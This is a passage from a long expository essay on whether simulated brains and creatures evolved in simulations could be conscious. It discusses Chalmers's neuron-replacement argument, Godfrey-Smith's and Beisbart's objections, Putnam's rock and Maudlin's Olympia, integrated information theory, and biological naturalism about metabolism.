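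Joe had vivid experiences at the start and, we are supposing, has none at the end. If they disappeared all at once, then replacing a single neuron ended all his experience, even though replacing billions of others had no such effect. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. The alternative is that the experiences fade. Halfway through, the shirts might look pale pink to Joe, and the noise of the crowd might be a faint hum. Joe would still say that the shirts were bright red and the crowd was deafening, and he would mean it, because Chalmers assumes that Joe's judgements, like his words, depend on how his brain is organised, which hasn't changed. Joe would be conscious, attentive and reasonable, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the experiences don't fade, in which case the silicon brain is conscious.

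The argument depends on the premise that the chips leave Joe's organisation unchanged, and therefore his reports and judgements too. Without that premise, Joe might say halfway through that the colours were fading. He would then be right, and his case would support the view that chips can't produce experience.

A biological naturalist can also accept that premise but reject the conclusion Chalmers draws from it. If experience depends on living tissue and judgement depends on organisation, then replacing the tissue while keeping the organisation should produce a reasonable man who is wrong about what he feels. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Their thinking is impaired in a way that Joe's isn't, so the comparison is imperfect, but they show that sincere reports can be badly wrong. Chalmers's argument makes the biological view look strange but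 doesn't show that it contradicts itself.

It also starts with a human brain, which we already know is conscious, whereas an evolved creature isn't copied from any such brain. In *Reality+*, Chalmers writes that if one digital system turns out to be conscious, there is no general reason why others can't be, and "the floodgates will open". That removes one objection to conscious simulated creatures, but doesn't tell us which ones are conscious. If organisation is what matters, a simulated creature is conscious provided that a biological brain organised the same way would be, and we may not know whether it would. Going from a skull full of separate chips to a single computer that calculates what they would all do is a further step, which depends on whether the computer's parts interact as neurons do.

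### Milliseconds and brain waves

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, disputes the premise about unchanged organisation. In the thought experiment in *Reality+*, a computer simulates every neuron in a brain perfectly. Godfrey-Smith replies that "perfectly" has no clear meaning in this case. If a chip responds a tenth of a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced, or two signals that used to arrive together now arrive slightly apart, the brain works slightly differently. Real devices can only be more or less similar to neurons in what they do.

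Godfrey-Smith argues that an experience could last a millisecond longer even if the person having it couldn't tell. Small changes inside the brain will also lead to small changes outside it, such as a hand that stops a millimeter further to the left. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the differences add up. He concludes that the replacement story gives us no reason to think that Joe's experience stays the same. It might change a little at first and a lot later, and it might fade.

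He also guesses at which details matter, drawing on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies. Neurons send each other sharp electrical pulses, or spikes, and most computer models of the brain mainly represent these. Slower electrical waves also spread over large areas as ions (charged atoms) move rhythmically in and out of cells, in amounts too small to set off a spike. The waves make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes affect the waves in turn.

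The simple neuron from the discussion of brain copying can show what a wave might do. With its usual threshold of 10, the neuron fires on the fourth step. If a passing wave lowers the threshold to 8, it fires on the third step, when its charge is 8.13. If the wave raises the threshold to 11, it fires on the fifth. In van Swinderen's picture, a neuron that fires a moment earlier or later takes part in the activity of a different group of cells. A chip that ignored the waves would still fire on the fourth step, so it would often join the wrong group.

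Godfrey-Smith calls this "the bet I would make", and doesn't claim to have shown that experience depends on the waves. He says the same of the other theories that tie experience to physical details of the brain, including those that identify it with electromagnetic fields. He claims that nobody has given a good positive reason to believe in substrate independence, which he treats as a matter of degree and thinks there isn't much of.

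### How exact does a replacement have to be?

In his reply, Chalmers drops the word "perfect". A simulation of a human being only has to match some way a person could have been, not any actual person. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did. Since the brain can't rely on exact timing, a replacement needs to be only as precise as the noise allows. If the noise itself matters, the programmer can simulate that too.

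This deals with small random errors, but not with chips that are always late. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of 100 chips. If each chip is typically a millisecond early or late at random, most of the errors cancel, and the signal typically arrives about 10 milliseconds early or late. If each chip is a millisecond late every time, the signal arrives 100 milliseconds late, a delay that random errors of this size would almost never cause. So the replacements' errors must be small and also have the right pattern, which is hard to engineer but not impossible.

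Chalmers adds that his argument never needed identical behaviour, only that Joe goes on behaving like a human being and doesn't start reporting that his experiences are fading. This seems to answer the point about timing. If the shirts have faded to grey for Joe, and the only change in his behaviour is that he says "bright red" 3 milliseconds late, he is as badly mistaken as he was in the original story.

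The waves are a more serious problem, because leaving them out could change what a brain does by much more than a few milliseconds. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes an objection by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks a device with exactly the inputs and outputs of a neuron would have to be something more like a duplicate of one. A chip surrounded by living cells would have to respond to their waves and help produce them, so it would have to move ions. A brain full of such devices might well be conscious, but we would learn very little about digital computers from it.

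A defender of the argument could reply that only the chips next to living cells have to move ions. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can send each other numbers that stand for the wave. By the end of the operation, only the chips where nerves enter or leave the brain still need to deal with living tissue. But then the surgeon has replaced waves with numbers along the way, and our only evidence that Joe's experience survived is that he says so.

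### Representing a wave and realising one

The same issue comes up when a computer simulates the whole brain, with no surgery involved. Godfrey-Smith says "We can simulate all that" could mean two things. A model might only represent a process, as a tide table represents the tides, or it might realise the process, so that the process itself takes place in the model. He thinks experience requires the process to be realised. A program could simulate the brain's waves by treating a block of memory as a map of the brain and quickly writing new values to each address, but this would not give the computer waves of its own. The computer would need some version of the process, perhaps in another material, whose parts were related to one another in the right way. It isn't enough that their relations can be matched up with those in the brain.

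Chalmers answers that the computer's parts really do affect one another, in genuine patterns of oscillation. At a certain level of abstraction, he says, this replicates the dynamics of the neurons rather than only representing them. Suppose that the simple neuron's threshold is stored in one part of the computer's memory, and that the program raises and lowers it to imitate a wave. If someone changes the stored value from 11 to 8 soon enough, the neuron fires on the third step instead of the fifth. Changing a number in a printed tide table would not change the numbers after it.

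Both can be right, because they are describing different processes. No ions cross membranes in the computer, so it doesn't realise a brain wave in the physiologist's sense. But a quantity in the computer does rise and fall, and this affects when other quantities change. If that is all a wave of the relevant kind requires, the computer realises one.

In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) does not address the point about real dynamics. He says he never thought the simulation hypothesis required perfect copies of actual people. His target was the argument for substrate independence, in which Chalmers himself uses perfect simulations as a premise. He quotes another passage from *Reality+*, in which Chalmers says that a perfect simulation of his brain and body would behave exactly like him. This criticism of the book is fair, but it does not answer the weaker argument, which uses noisy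 and merely humanlike replacements.

Chalmers had suggested that even a sceptic should give at least a 10% chance to conscious humanlike simulations being possible, and 10% to somebody making a great many of them. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure, provided that "humanlike" is taken broadly. He rejects the second as far too high, because he doubts that anyone would bother to simulate billions of people along with everyday experiences such as hot showers and skateboard crashes. His doubt is relevant to whether we are living in a simulation ourselves, but not to whether creatures in one particular simulated world would be conscious.

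### Which level matters?

Chalmers thinks the real disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness. We can describe a brain wave in full detail as particular ions crossing particular membranes, more abstractly as an electrical rhythm, or more abstractly still as a pattern in which some quantities speed up or delay changes in others. A digital computer can realise that pattern. Whether this is enough for experience depends on whether the ions and voltages contribute anything besides carrying the pattern.

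The level can't be the most detailed one. The arrangement of ions in the brain differs from person to person and changes from one second to the next, yet people go on having experiences, and apparently similar ones. Sandy relies on this fact in Hofstadter's dialogue. But all the brains we know of consist of living cells that move ions across membranes, so we can't tell from them whether that particular detail matters.

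Speed shows more clearly how the two levels can differ. Suppose a wave in a simulated brain repeats 40 times a second, and the host computer runs the simulation a thousand times slower than real time. The corresponding values in the computer's memory will rise and fall once every 25 seconds. Within the simulated world, every neuron still fires at the right point in the wave. If only the pattern matters, the slowness makes no difference, as Moravec thought. But if experience depends on a physical rhythm of a certain speed, the creature may experience nothing, even though every number in the program is correct.

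Chalmers expects that surgeons may be replacing neurons within decades, and that the results will help to decide the matter. If patients with good replacement chips for part of the visual brain said that colours looked washed out on one side, that would be strong evidence against his view, because it would suggest that the chips lacked something that matters. If they reported no change, that would support his view, but only for people who trust the reports. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the ions in neurons would reply that patients whose experiences had faded would report the same thing, as long as their brains' organisation was intact.

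A simulation of a human brain contains numbers that stand for ions, but brains that evolved in an invented world might carry signals by means that have no counterpart in our physics. These creatures could still have experiences if experience requires only a certain pattern of influence and evolution produced that pattern from whatever their world provided.

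## Does the computer have the causal structure that a mind needs?

The host computer carries every influence between simulated neurons indirectly, whatever the neurons are made of in their own world. Two units, A and B, are enough to show this. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A starts on and B starts off, they keep swapping: 10, 01, 10, 01. An engineer could build the pair from two switches and two wires, one carrying A's state to B and the other carrying B's state to A.

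Ordinary computers are stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in memory along with their data and have a processor that carries out the instructions in turn. To simulate the pair, a computer can keep A's state in a memory cell a and B's state in a cell b. Copying b into a and then a into b would fail, because the first copy would erase the old value of a, so the program first saves that value in a third cell, r.

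| Instruction just completed | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy a into r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy b into a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy r into b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who looks at a and b only after each round of three instructions will see 10, 01, 10, 01, as in the wired pair. Interventions also have the same effects. Switching A off at the start keeps both units off, and writing 0 into a before the first round keeps both cells at 0.

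But the computer's cells don't act on each other directly. In the wired pair, cutting the wire from A to B stops A from affecting B but leaves B's effect on A intact. The computer has no such wire. One processor carries both influences, so both stop if it fails. A programmer could imitate the cut by deleting the third instruction, but that instruction is part of a program, which the wired pair doesn't have. The computer also passes through the state 00, which the wired pair never enters from this starting state.

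A simulated brain has billions of units instead of two, and on an ordinary computer their influences on one another still pass through a limited number of processors. Philosophers largely agree on these facts but disagree about whether a mind needs direct connections between its units.

### Beisbart on brains and hardware

Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims*, argues that a brain and a computer simulating it have too little in common for us to expect the computer to be conscious. His target is Bostrom's simulation argument, which assumes that detailed brain simulations would produce experiences. Beisbart accepts, for the sake of argument, that any matter with the right structure would be conscious, and asks whether the hardware of a general-purpose computer has that structure. He leaves aside special machines whose chips are connected the way neurons are.

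Suppose the program prints the simulated brain's state after every step. Beisbart pairs the computer's state just before each printout with the brain states that fit the printout. If one computer state leads to a later one, then the brain states paired with the first lead to brain states paired with the second. Otherwise, scientists couldn't learn anything about brains from the simulation. But the pairing matches only whole states, and leaves out how the parts of each system bring about the next state.

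Beisbart finds two differences between the parts of a computer and the parts of the system it simulates. First, a program may store the same variable in different places at different times, so there may be no fixed piece of hardware for a given neuron. Second, even if every variable has a fixed place, its immediate causes are different. The motion of a particle in a simulated galaxy depends on the positions of all the other particles, but the computer may update the register that stores its position by adding the contents of one other register. The stored program determines which addition the computer performs, and nothing in a galaxy or a brain corresponds to that program.

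He then presents a dilemma about the computer states that match conscious brain states. As states of hardware, they may have little in common except the printouts that follow them. If being in one of these states makes the computer conscious, then a very artificial property makes a real difference in nature. If only natural properties of the hardware count, then a computer simulating a brain hardly differs from one simulating a galaxy, and we have no reason to think that only the first is conscious.

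The two-unit example weakens the first half of this dilemma. The states in which a holds 1 do have something in common, which is that b will hold 1 after another round. This is true of the hardware whether or not it prints anything. If the program moves a's value elsewhere, the hardware must still be able to retrieve it, so there is a physical fact about which cell now plays A's role. Indirect influences also occur in brains, where most neurons affect their neighbours by releasing chemicals into a gap. Beisbart is right that computers still differ in using a shared device, directed by a program, to carry all the influences, but his argument doesn't show that experience requires separate connections.

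Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, claims that a computer can simulate the causal structure of thinking but can't implement it, any more than it can implement the causal structure of a comet. He thinks we can imagine otherwise only because thinking is invisible to everyone except the thinker. Chalmers takes the opposite view in *The Conscious Mind*. He thinks minds, unlike comets, depend only on organisation, and he treats the processor as part of the route by which the voltages that stand for neurons affect one another.

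### Could a rock run the program?

Anyone who thinks that organisation is enough for a mind has to say when a physical thing has a given organisation. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that on a loose definition, everything has every organisation. A rock warming in the sun might have temperatures of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees at four successive moments. If 20.1 and 20.3 both stand for "10", and 20.2 and 20.4 both stand for "01", the rock goes through 10, 01, 10, 01, just as the two units do. With a longer code, the rock could match the entire history of a simulated creature. If matching that history were enough for experience, the rock would feel everything the creature supposedly feels.

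Chalmers replies that a system must also be one that would have done the right thing in circumstances that didn't arise. Of the wired pair's four possible states, 10 and 01 turn into each other, while 00 and 11 stay as they are. The rock's code doesn't cover 00 or 11. It also provides no way to switch A on without affecting B, because both values come from a single temperature.

Chalmers therefore breaks the program's state into components and requires a separate part of the physical system for each one. As Geiger and Harding (2025) explain, the causal relations among these parts must have the same structure as the program's transitions. Chalmers calls a program specified in this way a combinatorial-state automaton. The rock doesn't implement the two-unit automaton, but the computer does, if we look at it between rounds. Beisbart denies that a computer simulating a brain implements the same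 automaton as the brain, at least if the parts must be natural. A single memory cell seems natural enough, but this is less clear for a variable that keeps moving around the memory.

In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a problem for any theory that relies on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a machine switches two lamps on and off by following a recording of 10, 01, 10, 01. It would play the same sequence even if someone tampered with a lamp. Suppose we then add a real wired pair of lamps, and a sensor that switches control to that pair if anyone tampers. If nobody does, the wired pair never operates, but the combined machine would still have responded correctly to every disturbance.

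Maudlin imagined a larger machine of this kind, called Olympia, that replays a calculation by filling and emptying water troughs. Backup machinery can be connected to take over if the calculation has to go differently. If the calculation is supposed to produce experience, but only in a machine that would respond correctly to disturbances, then connecting the backups could create a mind without changing anything Olympia does. Maudlin found this unbelievable and concluded that computation can't be what produces experience.

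In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reply that the parts that would respond to a disturbance must also contribute to the actual run. The simulated pair meets this requirement, because the processor reads and rewrites a and b in every round. Olympia's backups do not, because an engineer could remove them without changing the run.

This excludes the backups, but much then depends on what counts as idle. Suppose a neuron stays silent for a second because it has received too little input. The other neurons might have done exactly the same things during that second without it. A rule that excludes Olympia's backups might also exclude this neuron, although supporters of integrated information theory think it contributes to experience.

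### Integrated information

Integrated information theory starts from experience instead of the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and it requires physical, not merely functional, integration. Its supporters think that every experience exists for whoever has it, is specific, forms a unified whole, has definite limits and has a structure. They look for physical systems whose causal powers have corresponding features. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, who published the current version in 2023, apply it to any set of units in a given state to work out whether and how much the set is conscious, and what its experience is like.

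The basic calculation compares how much information a whole and its separate parts give about their own pasts. If the wired pair is now at 01, it must have been at 10 one step ago. That is one of four possible states, so the pair's present state gives two bits of information about its past. A copied its present state from B, so A's present state alone gives no information about A's previous state, and the same is true of B. The whole gives two bits and the parts give none, so an early version of the theory assigns the pair a Φ of 2 bits. If each unit had copied itself instead, the whole would still give two bits, but the parts would give one each, and Φ would be zero. Later versions use more elaborate measures and include effects as well as causes.

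The theory also has a rule for where one conscious system ends. Among overlapping systems, only the one that exceeds its parts by the most is conscious, and the theory's supporters call it a complex. When two people talk, their brains affect each other much less than the neurons within each brain affect one another, so by this rule there are two minds and no joint one. The same rule determines the size of the units and the length of the time steps.

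Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use the theory to explain why people who lose most of the cerebellum remain conscious, although it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Their explanation is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. Tononi and Koch also predict that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, while neurons that a drug has disabled do not. On their account, a light detector attached to a one-bit memory has a tiny amount of experience, but a feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, has none, however intelligently it behaves.

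Some evidence from patients fits the theory. Researchers give the brain a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. The response is widespread and varied in conscious people, but local or uniform in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. The measure is clinically useful, but it tests the theory only indirectly, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. Other theories can also explain why a conscious brain gives a complex response.

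### A 117-unit computer

Tononi and Koch accept that a program might reproduce every relevant interaction in a human brain, down to the physics of its synapses, but they say the simulated brain would have only a virtual Φ. A simulated giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer, and they think a simulated brain likewise lacks the causal power that consciousness requires. One would have to analyse the computer's transistors to find out whether anything in it is conscious. They suspect that the transistors would form many tiny complexes and no large one.

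*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works out the causal structure of a computer small enough to analyse. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computer is built. It has 117 units and simulates a system of four on-off units, called P, Q, R and S. Four registers hold the simulated states of these units, and other units store a table that gives the next state for each of the system's 16 possible states. A selecting circuit looks up the entry for the present state, and a buffer holds the result until a clock lets the registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the system, but its registers go through the same states in the same order.

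The four original units form a single complex, with a high Φ for such a small system. The computer breaks up into 24 small complexes instead of forming one, and none has a Φ above 6. When Findlay and colleagues replaced the original with four units that follow a different rule, the new units had a substantially different causal structure, but the computer's complexes remained small and simple. Treating groups of components as larger units over longer times made no essential difference.

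The swapping program gives a rough idea of how this can happen. During each instruction, the processor copies one cell into another and the remaining cells keep their values, so a and b never act on each other at the same moment. The program also affects the cells, but they don't affect it, and the theory doesn't count a whole as integrated if influence between two of its parts runs only one way. Grouping three instructions into one longer step restores the swap. But the theory also requires larger units to be integrated in their own right, and a can copy b only by using a processor that b also needs.

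Marshall and colleagues argue that this kind of computer could be made large enough to simulate any system without ever forming a large complex. If they are right, creatures that evolve on such a computer have no experiences, however complicated their brains become. Small groups of circuits in the hardware might have traces of experience, but these would not belong to the creatures.

The result concerns one kind of host computer, and Marshall and colleagues leave open whether other kinds could be conscious. They plan to study neuromorphic computers, whose circuits work in parallel and send signals somewhat as neurons do. If one of these formed a large complex in the right way, the same simulated creature might have experiences on it but none on an ordinary computer. Moving Moravec's world from the neuromorphic computer to the ordinary one partway through a run could then end a creature's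 experiences without changing its behavior.

This dependence on hardware helps to explain why descriptions of the theory seem to conflict. According to the book *AI and Consciousness*, the theory might imply that some present AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could easily design highly conscious ones. Tononi and Koch emphasise that digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while simulating a brain. Both claims can be true if today's chips contain only tiny complexes and someone could wire up a large one.

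### Evolved brains with a calculated Φ

Supporters of the theory have also calculated integrated information for creatures that evolved in simulations. In 2011 Jeffrey Edlund and his colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, evolved simple simulated vehicles called animats to find their way through mazes. Each had a small network connecting its sensors to its motors, and the better navigators left more offspring. According to Tononi and Koch, the networks evolved for 60,000 generations, and the better the animats had adapted, the higher their integrated information was.

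In 2014 Larissa Albantakis and her colleagues evolved animats for a game in which blocks of different sizes fall from above. Each animat had to catch some blocks and avoid others. It had two sensors, two motors and four units in between. Because it saw so little of a block at once, it had to combine current and earlier sensor readings. As the animats improved, their networks became more integrated. They also gained more of what integrated information theory calls concepts, which are sets of units whose causes and effects can't be reduced to those of smaller sets. Both increases were larger in more complex environments, especially where the task required more memory.

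Limits on brain size may explain much of this. For a fixed number of steps, a feed-forward network can match the inputs and outputs of a network with loops, but it generally needs many more units. An animat with only four spare units does better if it can reuse them at the next step, which requires loops. If extra neurons had no disadvantage, natural selection might favour integration less strongly.

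The theory doesn't allow us to conclude that these animats were conscious. The researchers calculated the causal powers that the networks' units would have if they were physical parts wired together, which is why Tononi and Koch describe the integrated information as simulated. By their argument, any experience depended on the circuits of the host computer, whose Φ these studies didn't measure. On this theory, then, an emergent simulation could evolve the design of a conscious brain without containing a conscious brain. An engineer who built one of the evolved networks from real switches might produce a slightly conscious object.

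Functionalists can draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same results. Integration evolved in the animats because it helped them catch blocks, even though nobody rewarded them for integration itself. If consciousness depends on an organisation that a program can realise, then evolution in a simulated world may tend to produce some of that organisation.

### Doubts about the theory

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and his colleagues objected to the theory on the grounds that a feed-forward network can match a looped one. Suppose someone replaced a person's brain with a feed-forward system that behaved the same way, pressing the same buttons and giving the same descriptions of what it saw. The theory implies that the system would experience nothing. But experimenters rely on these responses to find out what people experience, so their experiments could not confirm the difference. Doerig and his colleagues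 concluded that the theory is either false or untestable.

Tononi and Koch had already proposed testing the theory first in healthy adults, for instance by checking whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia, and extending it to stranger cases if it succeeded. This is a normal way to do science, but in healthy adults physical wiring and functional organisation occur together, and anaesthesia disrupts both. Success in healthy adults wouldn't show which one a simulated creature would need to be conscious.

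In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory attributes too much consciousness to some very simple things. Under the theory, a large enough grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious, but Aaronson considered this implication reason enough to reject the theory. At the least, the theory departs far from ordinary judgements, since it implies that the grid would be conscious while a simulated animal that learned, hunted and fled from danger would not.

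In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on the gradual replacement of neurons to criticise the theory's opposition to functionalism. He also finds a tension in the theory's treatment of self-knowledge. Suppose, for example, that chips have replaced all Joe's neurons and are wired together as the neurons were. A single computer then takes over the work of more and more of the chips. Joe goes on saying that the players' shirts are bright red. If the theory is right, at some point his large complex breaks up, but neither his reports nor his beliefs about his experience change. Shanahan neither rejects the theory outright nor defends functionalism in particular.

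Integrated information theory is also disputed among scientists. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers called it pseudoscience in an open letter, but others, including some critics of the theory, thought the label unfair. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment that supporters of the theory and of a rival had helped to design. The results confirmed some predictions of each theory, but didn't show the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory had predicted. Neither the letter nor the experiment is much evidence about computers. The evidence about computers consists of calculations for very small systems and an argument that larger ones would be similar, and the calculations matter only if the theory is true.

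### What a simulation would have to share with a brain

Kanai and Ma agree that a conscious system's organisation must belong to the system itself, not just to someone's description of it. Unlike Tononi and Koch, they think a computer simulation might have such an organisation. They distinguish four relations that people often treat as the same when they say a machine simulates a brain. The last column applies each relation to the two units.

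| Relation | What it requires | Two-unit example |
|---|---|---|
| External simulation | Someone interprets the machine's states as states of the original | A person reads a and b as A and B |
| Implementation | The machine's states change as the original's would, for every relevant input and disturbance | All four states lead to the right next state |
| Intrinsic realisation | The states are also real distinctions in how the machine works | Changing a alone changes b one round later |
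| Duplication | The machine also has the original's physical make-up | A second pair of switches and wires |

Kanai and Ma think that consciousness would require intrinsic realisation. External simulation is too weak a condition, because even Putnam's rock can meet it if someone supplies a code. Duplication is a stronger condition than necessary if experience depends on organisation. A simulated brain is not a duplicate of a living one, and they think people who compare it with a simulated storm often mistake this for a failure of realisation.

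They also think it isn't enough for two systems to give the same outputs for the same inputs. Their example adds an input at every step to the wired pair. The first unit still copies the second. The second copies the first if the input is 0, and takes the opposite of the first's state if the input is 1. An observer sees only the first unit. If the pair starts at 10 and the input is always 1, the observer sees 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

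A computer with a register for each unit can produce this sequence. An unfolded circuit, which has no loops and uses new parts for every step, can also produce it. A lookup table could do the same by storing the right output for every possible series of inputs. For ten steps, there are 1,024 such series. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs couldn't tell the three apart.

Intervening on their internal parts can distinguish these systems. If an experimenter holds the second unit at 0 throughout, the observer sees 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Holding one register at 0 in the computer with registers has the same effect. The unfolded circuit has no single part that serves as the second unit throughout, so the experimenter would have to set a different part for each step. The table may have nothing that corresponds to the second unit. These differences would matter for consciousness if experience requires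 something that persists and acts on itself through a loop, as several theories hold.

Kanai and Ma's main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, and a simulation realises the same organisation as a conscious brain, then the simulation is conscious in the same way. They point out that the proof is almost immediate, because the first condition already implies that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. They don't claim to have proved that condition, or that today's computers meet the second. They do show that being a simulation isn't enough to establish that a system lacks consciousness. A critic has to name something in the brain's organisation that the simulation lacks, or argue that experience depends on more than organisation.

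One of their requirements is that a system's present state, described at the chosen level, determines its next state. In the swapping program, a and b meet this requirement between rounds but not halfway through one. After the second instruction both cells hold 0, and they will become 01 if r holds 1 but stay at 00 if r holds 0. So whether the computer has the pair's organisation depends on whether we may treat three instructions as one step.

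Supporters of integrated information theory choose the level with the greatest integration. Kanai and Ma leave the choice open. They suggest that starting from hardware components is a choice made from outside, since a system's real units might be combinations of components. They also allow that a system might support experience at more than one level. Marshall and colleagues can reply that they considered larger units and rejected them by the theory's own rules. Anyone who accepts those rules has a reason to deny that the simulated pair counts as an integrated whole. But some rule is needed even if we don't accept theirs, because otherwise almost any group of components might count as a mind.

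### Where one creature ends

The need for a rule is most obvious when a brain and a rock are regions of the same simulated array. One loop in the program may update every cell in the array, with no separate instructions for the cells that make up the brain. The same hardware then processes both the creature and the rock.

Interventions can still distinguish a simulated brain from a simulated rock. In a row of four memory cells, for example, the first two could swap values at each step, like A and B, and form a very simple brain, while the last two keep their values and form a rock. Flipping the first cell changes what the second cell holds one step later and what the first holds two steps later, but never affects the rock. Flipping a rock cell affects no other cell. The first two cells belong together because of how they affect each other, even though the same loop updates all four.

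If we change the program so that the second brain cell also depends on the nearest rock cell, the creature can see the rock. Flipping that rock cell now affects the brain, but flipping a brain cell still doesn't affect the rock, so we can treat the rock as part of the creature's surroundings. If the creature can also push the rock, each affects the other, and the boundary between them becomes a matter of degree. The same happens when a person pushes a real rock. Brains and rocks on Earth obey the same physics too, so having one set of laws doesn't rule out separate creatures.

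A creature in an emergent simulation may also move through the array. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a pattern called a glider recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so no particular set of memory cells is the glider. Similarly, when a creature walks across an array, different memory cells come to hold the state of its brain. Any small complexes in those memory circuits would stay where they were. Even if some of them had experiences, it would be hard to say why those experiences were the creature's.

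Suppose an engineer built the array without a central processor, by wiring each physical cell to its neighbours. The parts would then act on one another directly, as Beisbart wanted. But this machine would resemble Aaronson's grid. If the whole grid were more integrated than any region of it, then according to integrated information theory, only the grid as a whole would be conscious. The creature would be a pattern within one large mind and would have no mind of its own.

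Functionalists risk the opposite error of counting too many minds. Suppose a creature's brain has 1,000 simulated neurons, any 999 of which would be enough for experience. The array then seems to contain 1,001 overlapping minds, one for the whole brain and one for each way of leaving out a neuron. The same puzzle arises for human brains, where most people count one person.

A functionalist could borrow the rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems counts, and apply it to the simulated neurons instead of the transistors. Kanai and Ma note that one could in principle apply the theory's measure to units other than hardware components. The boundary might then fall around the creature's brain and leave out the rock. Tononi and Koch would object that this measures only a virtual Φ. The functionalist would answer that the influences between the simulated neurons are real,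 even though they pass through a processor.

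## What might a simulated world leave out?

Seth, citing work by Chintaluri and Vogels, notes that some of a neuron's spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. He also gives the example of nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes and affects neurons that no wiring map would connect. A programmer who copied a brain from its wiring would miss both effects, but the update rule of an emergent simulation already covers any simulated chemical that affects how a brain fires.

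Critics who say that code lacks something a mind needs may mean an influence or a material. Simulating a whole world answers them only if they mean an influence, which it can restore. It cannot supply a missing material, because simulated chemicals are not real chemicals.

### Can a program be alive?

In 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the first workshop on artificial life. He thought life depended on how material is organised, whatever the material, so a process in a computer could be alive. Philosophers call this claim strong artificial life. The weak version is only that programs help biologists study life. One of Langton's examples was Boids, a program by Craig Reynolds in which simulated birds follow a few simple rules about their neighbours and form flocks. Langton accepted that these are not real birds, but he thought they really flock.

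The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that simulations and realisations are different kinds of thing, and that adding detail to a simulation never turns it into a realisation. A simulation of a wing can calculate lift correctly without holding anything up, and simulating the air as well only adds more calculations.

In 1992 the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested asking, for each biological process, whether a program can carry it out or only model it. Avida's organisms really evolve, but digestion requires breaking down food, which a program can only model. Harnad took a stricter view in 1994, writing that a virtual organism might explain life completely but could no more be alive than a virtual forest fire could be hot. He did not rule out life in synthetic organisms built from physical parts.

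*Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) contrasts Seth's view with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led the BFF soup experiments, and James Manyika. They hold that life is inherently computational. Even if they are right that all living things compute, some things that compute may not be alive, and living things may also do things that a program can't copy.

### Starving while the power stays on

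The toy creature starts with an energy store of 12. Each step uses 3, and a meal adds 5. Without food, the store falls to 9, 6, 3 and then 0. In an emergent simulation, the creature can then no longer rebuild its simulated tissues, so they leak and scatter without any line of code marking its death. The program keeps updating the place where the creature was, and the host computer uses about as much electricity as before.

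A rabbit's body uses energy from food to repair itself, and it breaks down if the rabbit stops eating. When a simulated creature starves, the memory chips that record its body remain undamaged. Seth begins his case for biological naturalism with a line from the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Writers in this tradition think that things can be good or bad for an organism only because it might cease to exist. On their view, nothing can be good or bad for the simulated creature, because the machine's physical condition doesn't depend on whether the creature eats.

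Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in 1999 that the answer depends on what "metabolism" means. She distinguished three senses.

| What metabolism requires | Simulated creature | Robot that manages its own fuel | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depending on physical energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storing and budgeting physical energy of its own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Using that energy to build and maintain its own body through linked chemical reactions | No | No | Yes |

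Boden thought that life requires the third sense, which rules out strong artificial life. But her argument is about life, so someone could accept it and still believe that a lifeless thing can feel.

Functionalists can reply that a rabbit's atoms also survive its death, and only their arrangement, which needed food to continue, ends. The simulated creature is also an arrangement that needs food. If the programmer changes its store from 3 to 8 at step 3, it lives two steps longer. Its hunger can drive it to search for food, which is what a functionalist expects hunger to do. Avida's organisms even compete for a physical resource, the computer's limited processing time.

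A rabbit heals its wounds with energy from its food. In a simulation, electricity from the wall powers every change, whether a wound is healing or rotting, and the creature's simulated energy store only affects which change the processor computes. Anyone who thinks this difference matters to experience has to explain why the source of the power should affect whether a creature feels anything.

### Why metabolism might matter to experience

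In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith emphasised the scale at which cells work. Their molecular machinery is a few millionths of a millimetre across and sits in water, where other molecules constantly hit it. Its parts jostle at random rather than pushing one another along like gears, and the cell makes some outcomes more likely than others. Nervous systems evolved in bodies made of such cells, whereas engineers design computers so that random jostling doesn't affect the result.

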